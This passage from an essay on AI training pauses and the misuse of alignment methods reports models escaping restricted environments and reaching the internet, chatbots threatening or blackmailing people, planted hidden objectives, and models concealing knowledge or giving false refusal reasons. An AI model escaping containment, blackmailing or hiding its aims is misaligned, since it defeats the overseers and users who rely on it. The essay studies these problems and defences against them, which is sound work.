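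Within days, OpenAI had to stop again after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the pause covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and came at "a real competitive cost".

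During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, some of which let them reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). The results OpenAI announced were almost all about containing models, such as better monitoring and tighter network restrictions, and included no explanation of why the models try to get out.

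KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had already trained the model, so the halt affected its release rather than its training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes both such decisions and the training pauses as ways to gain time to meet its safety standards.

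Most recently, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

Outsiders can't check much of this because, as Tech Trenches points out, they never saw the original date and won't see the training start. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in a filing for its stock market listing, about a delay of more than a month, and it kept releasing products in the meantime. Tech Trenches still believes something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

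All these measures were meant to make time for security or alignment work, not to end alignment research. They were also short. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, while Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" in which to advance alignment. Three or four weeks is enough to repair a network, but probably not to find out why a model cheats, change the way it learns, and check that the change holds up over long tasks.

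### Does alignment research need stronger models?

A longer pause would help alignment only if alignment researchers could make good use of the time. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that they couldn't. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, she wrote, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of that work, has admitted that its efforts failed. In Belrose's view, real progress, such as RLHF and Constitutional AI, came only once researchers had large language models to work on. She expected a pause to bring back the earlier conditions, in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment can refute them.

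Her critics replied that the institute's failure might only mean that the problem is hard. RLHF makes a chatbot play a nicer character, and we may learn little from that about what a much more capable system would do. If so, the alignment work that came with large models has succeeded at an easier task, and its success is no reason to keep building them.

In *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say the claim about frontier models made somewhat more sense in 2015, when there was less to study. Since then, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, has threatened users, and other models have blackmailed people in experiments or repeatedly declared themselves to be Hitler. Nobody knows exactly why, and researchers could look for the reasons in existing models. Yudkowsky and Soares would go further than a pause, since they think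 today's way of building AI is a dead end for alignment and want researchers to look for another.

Amodei now agrees with these two fierce critics of his AI company that there is plenty to study without a stronger model, though he rejects their conclusion. He thinks that pausing made little sense in 2023 because the models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

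Belrose's history is therefore a better argument against pausing in 2019 than against pausing in 2026. She has a point that some failures appear only in more capable systems. Researchers working on GPT-3 could hardly have discovered that a thousand agents would recruit one another for an attack. But now that this has happened, researchers can study it for years with existing models.

She also worried about what happens when a pause ends. Suppose that powerful AI is five years away and developers pause for two. Chips improve in the meantime, so afterwards the developers make up one of the lost years:

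| | No pause | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Years until powerful AI | 5 | 6 |
| Years in which models are getting stronger | 5 | 4 |

The pause gives researchers an extra year if existing models are good enough for their research. If they can learn only from each new generation, they lose a year, because developers catch up after the pause and the last, most informative models arrive in quicker succession. Nobody knows how much developers would catch up, but limiting chips or the rate of training after the pause would slow them down.

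### Who would have to agree

If one company pauses training, it mostly helps its competitors, and a country that pauses alone may likewise help its rivals. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind them. A six-week delay would leave most of that lead intact, but the year or two Amodei wants would use up all of it, so he would need China to slow down as well. He proposes negotiating with Beijing while restricting its access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft.

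Donald Trump opposes a slowdown and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, wants the United States and China to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that people stay in control. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports both positions and smaller companies' objections. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, expects that under a freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate". He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

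The smaller companies' complaint is obviously self-interested, but it raises a serious concern about censorship. If a freeze leaves only three or four chatbots, a government has fewer companies to pressure, and a user who notices a slanted answer has fewer places to check it. A training pause intended to prevent an AI takeover could therefore make censors' tools more effective.

Belrose took the worry about concentrated power much further. She thought enforcing a worldwide pause would very likely need a global authority, and put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if such a pause worked. She put the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at only 1–2%. On those numbers, a successful pause would add far more risk than it removed. But someone who thinks alignment is likely to fail would reject the 1–2%, and the tyranny estimate depends heavily on the kind of enforcement.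 One of her opponents had in mind something closer to a nuclear treaty with inspections, which wouldn't require a world government. He also pointed out that countries had managed to ban CFCs, which were useful and profitable but damaged the ozone layer. However, industry had substitutes for CFCs, and nobody is offering one for frontier AI.

The companies' own proposals stop well short of a pause. OpenAI suggests that laboratories agree on capability thresholds, measured partly by how well a model predicts text, and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI doesn't say who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei would give regulators the legal power to block training, but in his November essay he still calls a pause "both infeasible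 and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that this is an objection to America pausing alone. He would like Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined.

### What biologists stopped

Biologists have paused dangerous research several times. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* mentions the Asilomar conference of 1975, which did much to keep early genetic engineering from outpacing scientists' knowledge of its risks. Three more recent cases are closer to the alignment dispute because the research was meant to protect people. In gain-of-function research, scientists give a microbe new abilities, often to learn how it might become dangerous on its own.

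In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin created versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked the journals publishing the work to leave out the details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments that could make the virus spread more easily in mammals, but they kept monitoring strains found in nature. The halt lasted about a year, and researchers lifted it in countries that had settled their safety rules. The board changed its advice during the halt, and the journals published both papers in full in 2012, while the experiments were still paused.

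The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, and asked scientists who already had money to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later made exceptions for ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such experiments before funding them.

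In May 2025, Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until his officials wrote a new policy. The policy was due within 120 days, but the White House missed the deadline. The order also ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries where the government thought oversight was inadequate.

All three pauses covered particular risky experiments rather than virology as a whole. They are a reasonable model for a halt to hacking tests with internet access, but a poor one for a halt to alignment research. A few dozen people could stop the bird flu experiments by signing a letter, and the American government could stop the later ones by withholding funding. Private companies fund most frontier AI, and they have customers waiting. Homeland Security News Wire doubts that commercial rivals will show the restraint that scientific rivals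 sometimes do, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

Biologists could also name the danger they feared and test for it, by checking whether a virus spread between ferrets. No test of a preference-training method can show whether its next user will be a hospital or a censor. Governments have strong reasons to keep a pandemic virus from escaping, but a government may itself misuse alignment research for censorship, and one that wants compliant chatbots is unlikely to enforce a ban on the methods that produce them.

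## What can reduce misuse while the research continues?

Ball and Hackemann accept that nobody can entirely remove the dual-use potential of alignment methods. To limit the damage, they propose outside oversight of AI companies, a wide choice of models, and more awareness among users and researchers. All three are easier to apply to a company than to a state, and some stop working when the state is the censor.

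### Published rules

When a company publishes the rules it trains its models to follow, outsiders can compare the models' behaviour with those rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out such rules for both ChatGPT and the models that other businesses build into their own products.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI commits never to let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or for "eroding participation in civic processes". For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, it also promises to tell people the important rules behind a model's behaviour, and to disclose more if it significantly changes that behaviour through system prompts or because of local laws. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a further promise never to use system prompts to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. OpenAI updated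 the Spec on 18 August 2026, but none of the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concerns these commitments.

The promises allow censorship that the law requires. Local versions of ChatGPT can't override the Spec's main principles, except to comply with the law. If a country ordered OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from discussing a massacre, the company could probably comply without breaking its own rules, provided it disclosed the change. Disclosure would help, since users who know about a restriction can look elsewhere. But a government that can order the restriction can probably also order the company not to disclose it.

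Businesses that build on OpenAI's models must follow its usage policies, but OpenAI only encourages them to follow the consumer promises. The Spec ranks instructions by who gives them, with OpenAI first, then the business, then the user. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that an explicit instruction can override, so a business could in principle use a prompt its customers never see to tell the model to take a side. OpenAI responds that users can always turn to ChatGPT, and that businesses with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. That may be true of a travel agency's chatbot, but it doesn't help pupils if the education ministry allows only one chatbot in schools.

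Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI also opposed the concentration of power in a few companies, in principles that Sam Altman published in April 2026. Yet the Spec's ranking puts OpenAI at the top. OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This worry is reasonable, but the policy gives the models little basis for resisting someone who has taken control of OpenAI and rewritten the rules.

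Anthropic addresses this problem more directly in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Claude must not help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. Claude is meant to act like one of the many soldiers and officials whose refusal can stop a coup. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. These rules cover general-use Claude models but not every specialised one, and they last only as long as the people who train Claude want to keep them.

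Publishing system prompts has already helped expose one case of misuse. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the "white genocide" incident in May 2025. When Grok praised Hitler that July, outsiders could read the instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, so they could identify a likely cause within days. Publication didn't prevent the answers, though, and outsiders can't be sure that a published prompt is the one the model receives.

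OpenAI has built and released a test of whether its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 clauses, or fewer than three prompts per clause on average. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87%, which still means nearly 80 failures. The prompts are everyday requests that aren't designed to trick the model, and a grader from the same company may share the biases it is supposed to catch.

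A model's failure to follow the Spec doesn't prove bad faith. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and training can also go wrong, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI has broken a promise or hasn't fulfilled it yet. OpenAI acknowledges that some promises, such as not optimising answers for revenue, concern its intentions in training rather than visible behaviour. Nobody can measure those intentions by asking ChatGPT questions.

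Customers may treat a published alignment method as proof that a model is aligned. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, write that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI made them value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated that claim.

### Testing from outside

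Outsiders can test a chatbot without the company's help by asking it questions and comparing the answers. Ball and Hackemann want standard tests of this kind for suppressed information and political bias. Most existing censorship tests deal with China or with historical figures, and most bias tests cover a single country or place models on a left-right scale. That scale can miss a model that defends one-party rule, because one-party governments have existed on both the left and the right. With broader tests, users could check which values a developer has trained into a model. Ball and Hackemann think a certificate based on such tests might also help sell the model.

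A good test involves asking a model the same question many times. After Dai and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models had begun refusing to repeat Wikipedia pages on abortion, they gave GPT-4.1 four pages, 100 times each.

| Wikipedia page | Refused in earlier monitoring? | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | yes | 100 |
| Abortion | yes | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | no | 75 |
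| Skilled worker | no | 0 |

In the other 12 attempts at the "Abortion" page, the model avoided the request without openly refusing. A tester who requested the page on anti-abortion movements only once would miss the restriction a quarter of the time. Making three requests would reduce that to less than 2%, if the answers are independent.

Slanted answers take much more work to detect. In the earlier example of a disputed law, preference training raised the share of sympathetic descriptions from 50% to 69%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance threshold, an auditor would need a little over 100 answers from before the training and the same number from after it. Someone would also have to judge whether each answer was sympathetic, and this would test only one question.

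The reasons a model gives for refusing are unreliable. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals. It gave this reason for refusing to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated more than 380 longer texts. Newer models such as GPT-5 also increasingly seem to cooperate but change or leave out part of the text, and Dai and colleagues don't count these answers as refusals.

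A company that knows the questions in a test can train its model to answer them while leaving its other restrictions in place, so auditors need to keep some questions secret. A censor could also use a public test to find subjects that its chatbot still discusses too freely.

Outside testing is one of the few remedies that work when a state is responsible for the misuse. If a government orders a chatbot to be censored, researchers abroad who can access it can test it and publish the results without that government's permission. However, the government can ignore the results and keep its own citizens from reading them.

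### Finding what a model conceals

Alignment researchers are also developing methods to extract information that a model has learned but withholds. They usually test these methods on models they have trained to lie, which may be easier to catch than models that conceal information for other reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models instead, because the models' developers had already trained them to conceal information.

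The team chose 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, favouring those that a Qwen model tended to answer falsely. It also compiled more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might include. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller of two Qwen models gave 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it gave 73%. The facts couldn't have come from those examples, so they must already have been in the model.

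When asked to judge one of their own answers as if another model had written it, the censored models also recognised falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Some of the methods for getting truthful answers work without access to the weights, and these also helped with three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1. No method eliminated every falsehood.

The facts in the study came from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, and a Google model checked them. This is good enough for Tiananmen, where there is plenty of other evidence, but it would be circular in a study of what American models leave out. Like jailbreaks, these methods can't recover knowledge that was filtered out.

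Hidden objectives are harder to look for, because the auditor may not know what to ask about. Researchers practise by planting one in a model. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), for example, a model had a hidden instruction to book only American Airlines flights, even when they cost far more. The researchers trained models to report such objectives when questioned, and made the test harder by supplying a cover story that would explain the suspicious bookings.

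Other methods examine the model's internals. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained one language model to describe another's internal state in words, and its descriptions revealed behaviour that the second model had learned to deny. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that many techniques of both kinds made auditors substantially better at uncovering facts that models had learned to hide.

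*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) presents a method for comparing a model's internal activity with that of a panel of other models and examining the activity that the panel does not account for. The researchers gave each of two models three odd objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert and defending Ptolemy's astronomy. They found features linked to each objective in the unaccounted-for activity, and suppressing those features strongly enough removed the behaviour completely. The method would presumably miss a political slant that every model in the panel shared.

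These results are encouraging, but the cases were easy. The researchers knew what they had planted, and a model that keeps recommending a dessert gives an auditor far more evidence than one with a hidden loyalty that activates once, in a crisis. Still, this work is the most promising way to catch a restriction that the developer denies, and a halt to alignment research would stop it too.

Censors can also use methods for finding out what a censored model still knows, by training the model to hide it better. Similarly, a lie detector used to reward true answers during training would reward false ones if a developer reversed the sign of the reward. The most thorough methods also need the model's weights. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models, but their government could order them to stop publishing them if it disliked the results.

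### A choice of models

Even a perfect audit does little good if users have no better chatbot to switch to. Ball and Hackemann don't expect any single model to be neutral, because people will never agree on what neutrality looks like in practice. They think the best protection is to have many different models, as with newspapers.

This works only if the models have different faults. Suppose each chatbot has a 20% chance of leaving out an important fact. If the omissions are independent, a user who asks three chatbots will miss the fact 0.8% of the time. If all three learned from the same censored text, the figure could stay at 20%.

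Casademunt and colleagues found signs that censorship can spread in this way. Training a Qwen model on a standard set of ordinary chat questions and answers made it more truthful about the censored subjects. When they kept the questions but used DeepSeek's answers, it became less truthful. A version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Meta's Llama produced far fewer falsehoods than the original, possibly because Llama was uncensored. A market with ten chatbots may therefore offer little real choice if most of them descend from one model or learn from its output.

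Models that anyone can download offer some protection, because nobody can secretly change the copy on a user's own computer. Byrne mentions the idea of forcing Anthropic to publish its weights so that everyone has a "personal defense AI", mainly to show that regulation isn't the only possible response to AI risk. Publishing the weights would also give criminals the same model, with safeguards they could remove.

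Ball and Hackemann want to prevent monopolies but don't explain how, and the cost of training a leading model keeps most newcomers out. Users' choice also depends on what the state allows. Where the government blocks foreign chatbots and every domestic one has to pass the same ideological test, more competition improves the chatbots but leaves the same gaps in all of them.

Users also need a reason to compare answers. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which short media literacy lessons made people better at detecting misinformation. It isn't clear that such lessons would work as well for chatbot answers, because a slanted answer may contain no false statement to detect.

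### What the law can do

Regulators can demand information that outside testers never see. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to disclose their training methods and data to the authorities. Ball and Hackemann would like independent auditors to see this material too. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

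The Act also bans manipulation that uses deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that described one party a little more warmly than another would probably fall outside this ban.

State laws in the United States have mostly addressed other dangers. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. A company could comply fully with this law even if its chatbot denied a historical massacre.

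The First Amendment limits what the US government can order a chatbot to say, but it may also protect owners who slant their own chatbots. It could even block a law requiring chatbots to be politically neutral, since officials would have to decide what counts as neutral. A law requiring owners to disclose any slant would probably be easier to defend, because they would still be free to take a side.

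These measures all depend on independent courts and on officials with the skill to check a model. European regulators could examine a Chinese chatbot offered in Europe, but they can't change what it tells people in Shanghai. Chinese law requires chatbots to censor some answers, so a provider would break the law by giving them.

### What researchers can do themselves

Many AI conferences ask researchers to include a statement on the social effects of their work. A statement can't stop a government from misusing a method, but writing one might lead a researcher to notice a possible misuse before publishing.

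So far this hasn't worked well. Ball and Hackemann cite Ashurst and others (2022), who studied the statements submitted to NeurIPS 2020, a leading AI conference, and found that most authors engaged superficially and emphasised benefits over harms. Computer scientists interviewed by Do and others (2023) agreed that they should consider unintended consequences but rarely did, partly because academic culture rewards speed. ICML, which gave Ball and Hackemann their award, makes the exercise easy to skip, because its 2026 guidelines offer authors a ready-made sentence to use when the effects of their work are already well established.

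Smart and colleagues read 94 of the most-cited value-alignment papers that built on four influential ones, including those by Askell and Bai. Most don't even define the values they want to align AI with, and rely on people's preferences as a substitute. The sample ends in 2024, so newer papers may do better. But a researcher who never asks whose values a method serves is unlikely to warn readers that a censor could supply different ones.

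A more useful statement would address a specific question, such as whether a new refusal method can make a model refuse questions about political history as reliably as requests for bomb recipes. The researchers could test this and report the result.

A censor would be interested in that result too, which is a reason to publish selectively. Researchers can describe a method but hold back the finished dataset or the trained model, so that anyone who wants to misuse the method has to repeat part of the work. This would discourage small groups, but the states and large companies that Ball and Hackemann worry about most have the resources to repeat it.

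Withholding also makes claims harder to check. Casademunt and colleagues released their prompts, code and transcripts, so anyone who doubts their list of facts can examine it. Dai and colleagues published every page they used, which lets a journalist see exactly what a model refused and when. Chinese developers can use the same material to find the gaps in their restrictions, but an accusation of censorship isn't very convincing if nobody else can repeat the test. The case for publishing a method is much weaker when it mainly makes restrictions harder to notice, unless publishing it also helps outsiders detect it.
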